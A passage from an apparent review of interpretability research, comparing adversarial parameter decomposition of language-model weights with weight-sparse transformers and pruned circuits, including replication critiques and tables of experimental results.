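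*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* explains why this method didn't scale. Each part takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 parts would take 10,000 times the memory. The researcher also had to choose in advance how many parts each input could use, and the method found the right parts only within a narrow range of settings. Finally, it used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a part, and such estimates are often inaccurate, as they are in attribution patching.

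The stochastic method instead splits each weight matrix W into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

A subcomponent reads along v_c and writes along u_c, like one term of a singular value decomposition. A 768 × 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but one subcomponent needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which superposition requires. A mechanism that needs several directions or matrices has to be assembled from subcomponents afterwards.

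The method gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. A value of 0 means that we can remove the subcomponent completely without changing the output, and a value of 1 means that we can't remove any of it. Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so a separate network learns to predict it. During training, a mask m multiplies each subcomponent:

m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r between 0 and 1

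The mask can take any value from g to 1, so it is always 1 when g is 1. The stochastic method draws r at random and penalises any difference between the masked network's output and the original's. A second penalty pushes every g towards 0. A subcomponent's importance should therefore stay high only where removing it changes the output.

Random draws seldom hit the worst combinations, however. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, they could find other permitted masks that made the output worse than random guessing. Their adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which they published in April 2026, therefore also uses gradient ascent to search for the values of r that do the most damage. Its training objective has five terms:

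| Term | What it penalises | Property it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output under the most damaging masks found | removal in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output under random masks | removal in any combination |
| Importance minimality | high causal importance | few subcomponents per input |
| Frequency minimality | subcomponents that matter on many inputs | simplicity |
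| Delta penalty | the gap between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights | adding up to the original |

Any remaining difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts becomes an extra part, called Δ, so the total is always exact. Its causal importance is fixed at 0, so removing it must also leave the output unchanged.

Training includes a frequency penalty because a rank-one matrix can still do two jobs. Suppose two subcomponents write along the same direction u but read along different directions, v₁ and v₂, on different inputs. Their sum, u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, is also rank-one. If each matters at 250 positions in a text, the merged version matters at 500, and the importance penalty is the same either way. The frequency penalty for a subcomponent that matters at n positions is n · log₂(1 + n). This is about 4,480 for the merged version and 3,990 in total for the two separate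 ones, so training favours keeping them separate. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this penalty largely by trial and error, and they say nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

### Why removal in any combination matters

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the strictest of the four properties with a counterexample. It has an invented part for every input in the data, which gives the right output on that input but has nothing to do with how the network works. One leftover part makes the total correct. Each input then needs only one part, and the output is perfect when all the others are removed, but the decomposition is a lookup table of the training data.

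A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it computes y = 3x₁ + x₂, and the data contain only the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1), with outputs 4 and 7.

| Split of the weights (3, 1) | Parts | Needed on (1, 1) | Needed on (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part per weight | (3, 0) and (0, 1) | both | both |
| Lookup table | (0, 4), (0, 7) and (3, −10) | only (0, 4) | only (0, 7) |

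Both splits add up to (3, 1), but the lookup table needs fewer parts on each input. It also wrongly suggests that the network ignores x₁. The error shows up when only some of the supposedly unneeded parts are removed. On the input (1, 1), keeping the part (0, 7) gives 4 + 7 = 11 instead of 4.

Researchers need the same condition to combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model. If one set of parts explains the model's output on the first input and another set explains its output on the second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

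The condition also identifies parts whose contributions cancel. In the earlier network that detects whether exactly one input is on, the contributions of h₃ and h₄ cancel when both inputs are on. Removing both parts doesn't change the answer, but removing only h₄ changes it from no to yes, so both count as needed.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. When only x₁ is on in that network, h₁ and h₃ each contribute ½, and either alone is enough for the network to answer yes. If a decomposition only has to preserve that answer, it can mark one of them as needed and leave the other out. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) warn that mechanisms could be lost this way and note that work on full decompositions hasn't addressed the problem either.

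### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tests the method on small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. The method recovered these mechanisms in every case, including two networks on which the attribution-based method had been very hard to get working. One stores features in superposition and then passes them through an extra identity matrix, and the other spreads its computation over several layers.

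One of the test networks was built to perform computation in superposition but turned out not to. Braun and colleagues had designed its "compressed computation" task, in which 50 ReLU neurons must compute the ReLU of 100 inputs, only a few of which are active at a time. The task seemed to require neurons to share the work of computing several features. Later in 2025, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the trained network's advantage came from its residual connection, which carries the inputs past the neurons and mixes them slightly. The decomposition's success on this network is therefore weak evidence about computation in superposition. It still shows that the method can find more parts than a matrix has dimensions, because the method finds 100 in the input matrix, one for each feature.

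Researchers have since repaired the testbed by removing the residual connection and training on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Removing the connection alone didn't help, because the network then computed half the features and ignored the rest. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, so training favors the first. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.82, so training favors the second option, and the network has to handle every feature reasonably well.

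The repaired network gives each feature a code of five to seven neurons, much like the feature channel codes of Adler and colleagues. Moving one feature's hidden values onto another feature's neurons generally makes the network output the second feature. Given the codes, three numbers describe most of the rest of the network: one weight for neurons in a code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. A network built from this description has an error 1.13 times that of the trained one. The researchers plan to run parameter decomposition on the repaired network next, which would be the harder test the original was supposed to provide.

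### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 possible subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 of these were live, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At each position in a text, the model needed about 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2.1%.

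The loss depends on which subcomponents remain. The last column of the table shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
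| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means the typical probability of the right token falls by about a fifth. This cancels most of the improvement from the last seven-eighths of the model's training. The 205 subcomponents per position therefore describe a much less trained model fairly well, but they leave out some of what this model learned.

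The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 with anywhere from half to four times as many possible subcomponents, and with a slightly different definition of "live". This is reassuring because a lookup table would have kept growing as more subcomponents became available.

The network that predicts causal importance is a weakness in the explanation. It is an eight-layer transformer that reads activations from across the model, and its dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. By a rough count, training it took about twice as much computation as training the language model. Nobody has explained how it predicts when each subcomponent matters. Researchers can check its predictions by removing subcomponents, but they can't yet replace the predictions with a rule.

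### Attention spread over several heads

Circuit analysis usually treats an attention head as one unit, but a subcomponent of a query or key matrix can span all the heads in a layer. In the model's second layer, one head places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads also attend to that token.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. They used the fact that a head's attention score splits into a sum over such pairs. For a query subcomponent c, a key subcomponent d and a distance of τ tokens, the pair contributes:

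(v_c · xᵢ) · (u_cᵀ R_τ u_d) · (v_d · xⱼ)

The first and last factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the subcomponents. The middle factor depends only on the weights and on R_τ, a rotation the model uses to encode distance. For this pair of subcomponents, the middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at long ones in several heads. The two subcomponents matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.

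An ablation confirmed the analysis of the weights. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent in that layer had no visible effect. The heads seem to share a rule for which tokens to attend to, but to read mostly different information from those tokens. The evidence that they read different information is weak, because the overlap in what they read was close to that expected of random matrices.

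The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries, which matters on 16% of tokens. The pair makes different heads attend back to a boundary at different distances. The query subcomponent therefore takes part in two behaviours, depending on the text.

Another query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but its causal importance is usually high only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". It has an effect only when a matching key subcomponent is active earlier in the text, and the two that match it respond to "it" and "there". A subcomponent can therefore activate strongly without being causally important. The matching is also crude, because a verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" several sentences back.

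### Closing a bracket

On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. To find out how it makes this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and searched for the smallest set that preserves this one prediction. They then drew an attribution graph with those subcomponents as nodes.

The search found that 14 subcomponents were enough for the model to predict ">" when all the others were removed. The set grew to 158 when the prediction also had to hold under adversarial masks, in which the optimiser can leave any of the other subcomponents fully or partly in place. The 14-subcomponent graph failed completely under these masks.

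The larger graph shows roughly how the model keeps track of the bracket:

1. In the second layer, attention carries information about "<" to the position of "v". It uses the previous-token pair and the boundary pair described above.
2. In the third layer, a query that responds to unclosed brackets looks for an opening bracket and brings over more detail. What arrived in the second layer partly triggers this query, so the two steps work in sequence.
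3. MLP subcomponents in the third and fourth layers raise the logit of ">".

Ablations in the full model support each step. Removing the graph's second-layer attention output subcomponents at "v" cuts the probability of ">" to 0.015. Removing the third layer's cuts it to 0.02, but the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts some bracket but has lost the information about which kind. Removing either of the two most influential MLP subcomponents lowers the probability of ">" to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046.

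The 158-part graph is misleading when the parts outside it are simply switched off. In that test, removing the second layer's attention output left the probability of ">" near 1, even though the same removal ruins the full model's prediction. Under adversarial masks, the same removal lowered the probability to 0.021, in line with the full model.

The prompt "The princess lost" gave a similar result. Six subcomponents were enough to predict "her". Some carry the fact that the princess is female to the next position, and others predict a pronoun after "lost". With only these six, the probability of "her" was 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model, but it fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks. The six leave out whatever suppresses competing predictions. A graph built to withstand these masks needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability still fell to 0.443 under them.

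Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the literature on circuits, since most searches switch off everything outside the circuit at once. Their examples are good evidence for this. But the figures of 150 and 158 depend on how thoroughly the adversarial optimiser searches, and it took only four steps in these experiments, so these figures aren't the true sizes of the computations.

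Like other attribution graphs, these show influence on one prompt but not the computation, so nobody could work out the model's output from them alone. To work it out, researchers would need to describe how subcomponents combine inside the MLP neurons, where the nonlinear step happens. Bushnaq and colleagues have done only a preliminary study of this.

### How much robustness is enough?

VPD asks for outputs that survive any combination of removals, but the decomposition of the language model falls well short of that. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original output and the masked output while giving the adversarial optimiser more and more steps:

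| Steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, removing subcomponents that supposedly don't matter therefore produces a far higher divergence than uniform guessing would.

They reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In superposition, every inactive mechanism adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. In the earlier example of 1,000 terms of size 0.01 with random signs, an optimiser that keeps only the roughly 500 positive terms raises the total from about 0.3 to about 5, which would change the output even though the decomposition was correct. To limit this, the test requires the optimiser to make the same removals for every text in a batch, because the signs of the noise differ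 between inputs.

As a practical standard, they propose that the decomposition should be robust enough to survive the removals researchers are likely to make when they study or edit the model. They admit that this isn't fully satisfying, and they expect that later versions can be much more robust.

The argument about noise is sound, but it doesn't show that noise explains the table. The optimiser could also be finding real faults in the decomposition, which would produce the same divergence. The practical standard works for a planned edit, which researchers can test directly. It helps less with the larger aim of adding up many small explanations, because nobody knows in advance which combinations that will involve. Bushnaq and colleagues name this as their main uncertainty.

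### Editing a model through its parts

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that are active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and hardly anywhere else. They replaced the write direction of one of them with a direction that raises the logit of "o". The edited model tends to turn emoticons into surprised faces, like ":o".

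Bushnaq and colleagues compared their manual edit with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. They suggest that such edits could be useful where labelled examples are scarce. The comparison partly supports this, since the fine-tuning examples were texts that the subcomponent had picked out.

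Vigouroux and Sharkey provide a stronger test, though Sharkey also helped develop VPD. Their targeted method looks only for the subcomponents that matter on chosen inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix in one large remainder. It also trains on ordinary text, with the remainder switched on, so that the subcomponents don't interfere on other inputs. When they left out the ordinary text, removing any of the resulting subcomponents had heavy side effects.

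The researchers applied the method to a 12-layer model with two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one of the prompts. They chose two pairs of these and swapped the write directions within each pair, rescaling them to match. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

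The training doesn't reward successful swaps, so a successful swap is better evidence than a removal that the subcomponents match how the model stores these associations. The researchers tried only those two pairs, so they didn't select them from a larger number of attempts. But the associations are short and memorised, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect broader knowledge to be harder to edit.

The targeted method also takes much less computation than the full decomposition. On the four-layer model, it used about 7% as much to extract the parts that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The resulting 1,638 subcomponents roughly reproduced the model's output on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, and failed on every other language tested.

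### Criticism from outside

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, raise two objections. First, a matrix can be split in many ways, and the weights alone don't determine which split matches the mechanisms the model uses. Second, VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final output, and in a deep model that signal has to pass back through many layers before it reaches the matrix being split.

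VPD's own results lend some support to the first objection. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents and 1 for identical directions. The runs therefore agreed only partly, and the researchers suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one.

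To test their second objection, Cao and colleagues ran VPD on one matrix in each of three larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which one subcomponent was active and a fifth on which a different subcomponent was active, and asked it to pick the odd one. On Gemma-2-2B, VPD scored 0.20, the same as guessing, and their own method scored 0.62. VPD's subcomponents were also active on many of the same tokens as each other, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for those from their method.

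Their method learns features from the model's activations and assigns one subcomponent to each feature. It also trains the subcomponents to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't travel through later layers. Adding this second training objective to VPD improved its results, which supports the diagnosis.

The score of 0.20 is a serious reason to doubt that VPD scales well, but it comes from a rival team's training run, and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. The two methods also support different claims. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and survive removal in any combination, after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. Their subcomponents are much easier to interpret, but the dropped requirements are the ones that rule out a lookup table.

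## Does training with mostly zero weights make circuits readable and true to the model?

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the weights of a trained model. Another option is to train a weight-sparse transformer, in which nearly all weights are exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher can follow them one at a time. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI and found much smaller circuits in them than in ordinary, dense models. Researchers have since disputed whether these circuits match what the models compute.

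### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After each training step, the program keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, down to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again. Suppose a matrix may keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.7 and 0.2. The program sets the third to zero, but if the next step raises it to 0.8, the program keeps it and sets −0.7 to zero instead.

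Spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections, so limiting connections favours solutions that represent each feature with few neurons. It also leaves little room for interference weights. At a fixed width, removing more weights made the models' circuits smaller but their predictions worse. Making the models wider without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and improved the predictions. Bebchuk and Shavit also found that spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons improved accuracy in small logic networks.

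To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. They split the model into nodes, each of which is a single neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or one entry of the residual stream (a channel) at a point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

A search then selects which nodes to keep by learning masks, as Edge Pruning does, but for nodes instead of edges. It replaces each removed node's activation with that node's average over the training text. The search minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. The target is the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86 for the right continuation. Afterwards, the program rescales and shifts the circuit's logits to improve the fit, though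 the researchers aren't sure this step is justified in general.

### Closing a string

In one task, the model must close a string with the same type of quote that opened it. The opening quote shares a token with the bracket before it, so the input contains either `("` or `('`, and the model must output the matching `")` or `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, one of the circuit's two MLP neurons fires on double quotes and the other on single quotes. The following wiring fits that description and the published counts:

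| Edges | From | To | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | channel for the double quote | first neuron | detects a double quote |
| 1 | channel for the single quote | second neuron | detects a single quote |
| 2 | both neurons | "quote detector" channel | positive for either quote |
| 2 | both neurons | "quote type" channel | positive for a double quote, negative for a single one |
| 1 | "quote detector" channel | key of a later attention head | marks the token to attend to |
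| 1 | "quote type" channel | value of the same head | holds the information to copy |
| 1 | value | output channel | raises the logit of the matching quote |

The head's query at the last token is a positive constant, so the circuit needs no edge for it. Suppose the head gives the opening quote a score of 6 and each of ten other tokens a score of 0. The quote then receives 98% of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines the answer.

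Gao and colleagues also checked parts of this account on ordinary training text. The output channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, though they picked this channel as an unusually clean example. Treating the query as a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting the query to zero. The constant therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss on general text.

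Across the whole model, the two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges, nine of which are in the circuit. The researchers are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first.

### Counting brackets

Another task requires the model to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit works in three steps:

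1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a few channels that mark it as a bracket.
2. A head in the third layer attends equally to all tokens so far and averages this signal. The average serves as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in the fifth layer uses the average as its query. If the average is high enough, the head attends to earlier tokens and promotes a double closing bracket. Otherwise it attends to a "sink", an extra option that contributes nothing.

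If bⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, the measure after n tokens is:

depth = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

After ten tokens, two opening brackets give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 distinguishes a nested list from a flat one. But after 20 tokens, two opening brackets give 0.1, the same as one bracket after ten. If the explanation is right, a long nested list should make the model close it with a single bracket.

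The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, and its errors varied with the strength of the depth signal. The circuit also suggested a second trick, which was to put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list. The model then closed the list with two brackets. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's score, because they test predictions about the full model on inputs that the search never used. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that these models average brackets too, although the errors could have other causes.

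The explanation is simpler than the model, in which a head in the fourth layer repeats the averaging and strengthens the result. Gao and colleagues removed that layer's contribution and scaled up the third layer's to compensate. To test this on training text, they predicted the fourth layer's contribution from the third layer's, which raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token. Setting the fourth layer's contribution to zero raised it by 0.004. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

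They could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type. When the name comes up again, a later head uses the copied name to find that token and copies the type from it. Induction heads also find a token by using information that an earlier head copied to it.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

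The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the 20 tasks, than those in a dense model with the same loss on training text. Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, replacing only the circuit's nodes with their averages, and performance on the tasks collapsed. These models evidently don't have backups like those in the indirect-object circuit, which took over when the main heads were missing.

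The researchers acknowledge that the circuits don't pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, they found it much harder to get good results when they replaced the removed nodes' activations with values from other texts instead of averages. However, they argue that using averages gives more complete circuits than activation patching between paired prompts. In one version of the variable task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would miss the nodes that copy the name.

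Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that a modern graphics processor multiplies dense blocks of numbers about 16 times as fast as it does other arithmetic, and a model with scattered nonzero weights can't make full use of that speed. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this as a challenge.

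### Bridges to a dense model

The high cost would matter less if a small sparse model could help explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models alongside a dense model with the same number of layers. Before each attention and MLP layer, a bridge translates between the two. If hᵈ and hˢ are the dense and sparse models' residual streams at that point, an encoder f and a decoder g learn to satisfy:

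f(hᵈ) ≈ hˢ and g(hˢ) ≈ hᵈ

Training also runs hybrids of the two models. A hybrid starts in one model and switches to the other through a bridge, and its output has to match the dense model's. With L places to switch, there are about 2ᴸ possible hybrids, so the researchers trained only on those that switch once.

They then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they took a channel that represents the quote type in the sparse model and calculated how much it would change if the quote were single. They used the bridge to translate this change and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second experiment, they tried to make the dense model treat "return True" like "while True", which needs a colon after it. The probability of a colon rose, but less sharply.

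Both experiments show that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction in the dense model that affects its answer, but not that the dense model computes the quote type in the same way. The researchers chose both channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

### Four reasons to doubt the pruned circuits

Replacing thousands of nodes changes the conditions under which the few remaining ones work. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment to test whether the resulting circuits still reflect the original model. He trained two-layer models on simple stories and used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a name, a simplified version of the indirect-object task, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

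The finding of smaller circuits mostly replicated. On the first two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two did, and the difference was smaller. Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros instead of averages because this usually gave smaller circuits.

His first experiment searched for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task. After a sentence with a male name, such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is", and after one with a female name it had to predict "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. That is more than the ordinary pronoun task's roughly ten nodes, but still very few for something the model never learned to do.

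In a reply to the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition gives a likely explanation. Suppose two nodes add 2 and −2 to the logit of "is" after a male name, so they cancel in the full model. If the search keeps only the first node, the circuit predicts "is" even though the full model doesn't. The researcher suggests letting an adversary choose which of the removed nodes to put back, as in the adversarial masks of Bushnaq and colleagues. Restoring the second node would change the circuit's prediction and show that the circuit doesn't match the full model.

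The second experiment compared attention in the circuit and in the full model. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pronoun circuit uses the same head but none of its query or key nodes, so it attends to all tokens equally. It still works because its value nodes fire strongly on names and hardly at all on other words. A reader of the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to look for the name.

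Drori next checked whether individual nodes kept their roles in the full model. In one circuit, a node in the second layer is negative at the end of a question and close to zero at the end of a statement, and the circuit uses it to choose the punctuation mark. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question. The node distinguished questions from statements only once the search had removed some of its inputs.

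The last experiment tested circuits on slightly different prompts. In the simplified indirect-object task, the right pronoun refers to the first name. The search used only prompts with one male and one female name, so two rules gave the same answers:

| Prompt | Right answer | Use the gender of the first name | Use the opposite gender of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
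| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | him | her |

The full model was right on 89% of mixed-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't rely only on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed only the second rule and gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched. Adding same-gender prompts to the search would rule out these circuits, but a researcher has to know which ambiguity to look for.

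Part of the problem may be the rescaling step in each layer, which divides a vector by its size. Suppose the final vector has a size of 10 and a component of 1 in the direction of the right answer. Rescaling makes that component 0.1. If pruning shrinks the vector to a size of 2 but leaves the component at 1, rescaling makes it 0.5. A few nodes can then produce an answer that took many nodes in the full model. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values from the full model, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better to names of the same gender in one model, but worse in a smaller model, so this change doesn't solve the whole problem.

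These experiments are strong evidence against the search method, but weaker evidence against the circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted. They used averages instead of zeros, patched individual nodes to check their descriptions, and tested the bracket explanation on the full model. Drori accepts that averages might have given more faithful circuits in his models too, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would have had about 100 nodes. Another reply to his post reports that averages usually gave smaller circuits in the commenter's own experiments. Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training is useful. Nobody has yet shown that sparse models still have smaller circuits when the search has to find faithful ones.

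### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid pruning altogether in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They remove a single weight, leave the rest of the model intact and look for a short description of when the weight matters. Their method has three steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at each position in a large sample of text.
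2. Show a language model the passages that account for 90% of the total change, and ask it for short Python functions that describe what they have in common. A function might return "true" if the current token is "import" or "from", for example.
3. Test up to 100 such functions by switching the weight on and off according to each one, and keep the best.

Let L₀ be the normal model's loss and L₋ its loss without the weight. For a function f, L_f is the loss when the weight is on only where f is true, and L_not-f is the loss when it is on only where f is false. The two scores are:

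recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not-f − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. Switching it on only where f is true gives a loss of 2.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Switching it on only where f is false gives a loss of 2.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.8 here. A weight passes at 0.75.

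A function that is always true would score perfectly, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any function that is true at more than half of all positions. A function that is true at a random half of positions would score about 0.5. The limit is still generous, because a function that is true at half of all positions can pass by capturing three quarters of the weight's effect.

They tested OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and the dense model Pythia-70m. The last column of the table counts a weight only if its description reliably passes on ten more text samples.

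| Model | Pass on the text used to write the description | Pass on new text | Pass reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Their ranking is more informative than their values, which changed by up to 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the descriptions. The ranking stayed the same with all four language models tested.

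Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss so little that the effect is hard to measure, which puts the dense models at a disadvantage. Weights with large effects are more common in the sparse models, and about a quarter of those weights have reliable descriptions. The sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size, so measurement noise doesn't explain the whole difference.

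Individual weights can reveal distinctions within a neuron. One neuron in the OpenAI model fires on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, others for two- or three-digit numbers. Another weight, in the string-closing circuit, helps keep the model from closing a string too early. The best description based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When the description could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

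This test leaves the rest of the model in place, so it avoids the distortion that Drori found in pruned circuits. But it shows only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes or how it interacts with other weights. It can also miss a weight if another weight compensates for its removal. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description, though some may need descriptions that a short Python function can't express, such as "this word refers to a person".

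### Removing weights after training

Deleting the least important weights from a trained model takes much less compute than sparse training. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether this also gives simpler circuits in vision transformers, which classify images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, retrained the models to recover accuracy, and then searched for a circuit that reproduces the model's decisions about each of 100 types of object.

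Zhang took several steps to avoid misleading circuits. He required the search to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. He limited the rescaling step so that it could not amplify the few remaining nodes, which was one of the problems in Drori's experiments. He also compared circuits only after trimming them to be equally faithful. The table shows the results for models retrained on labelled images.

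| | Dense | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit's share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Circuit's weights as a share of the dense model's weights | 22.8% | about 7% | about 2.5% |

The pruned circuits contain about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense ones, but only because the whole model has fewer weights. They contain slightly more nodes and a slightly larger share of the model's remaining weights. The remaining weights divided more cleanly into groups by the measure of Filan and colleagues, but neurons and sparse autoencoder features were no more specific to one type of object than in the original dense model.

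The circuits still contained weights that matter for particular types of object. Zhang pruned a model without retraining it, then restored the deleted weights that were in the dense model's circuit for one type of object. This undid 93% of the damage to that type, averaged over all types. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

This result also affects how to read the 16-fold difference Gao and colleagues found, because they counted edges. A model with few weights has few edges everywhere. Drori counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. Sparse training therefore seems to do more than remove edges, although his counts come from the search method he criticises.

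Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse connections can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning after training only removes weights from a computation the model has already learned. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two methods on the same vision model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) explores a third option, rewriting a finished model's weights as products of sparse matrices.

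So far, the main benefit of sparse training is that it can make the description of a behaviour short enough to check by hand. A short description can still be wrong about the full model, so it needs tests like the one with long lists. Gao and colleagues interpreted three of their circuits in detail but reported such a test for only one.

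## Which approach describes the same model better when they are measured side by side?

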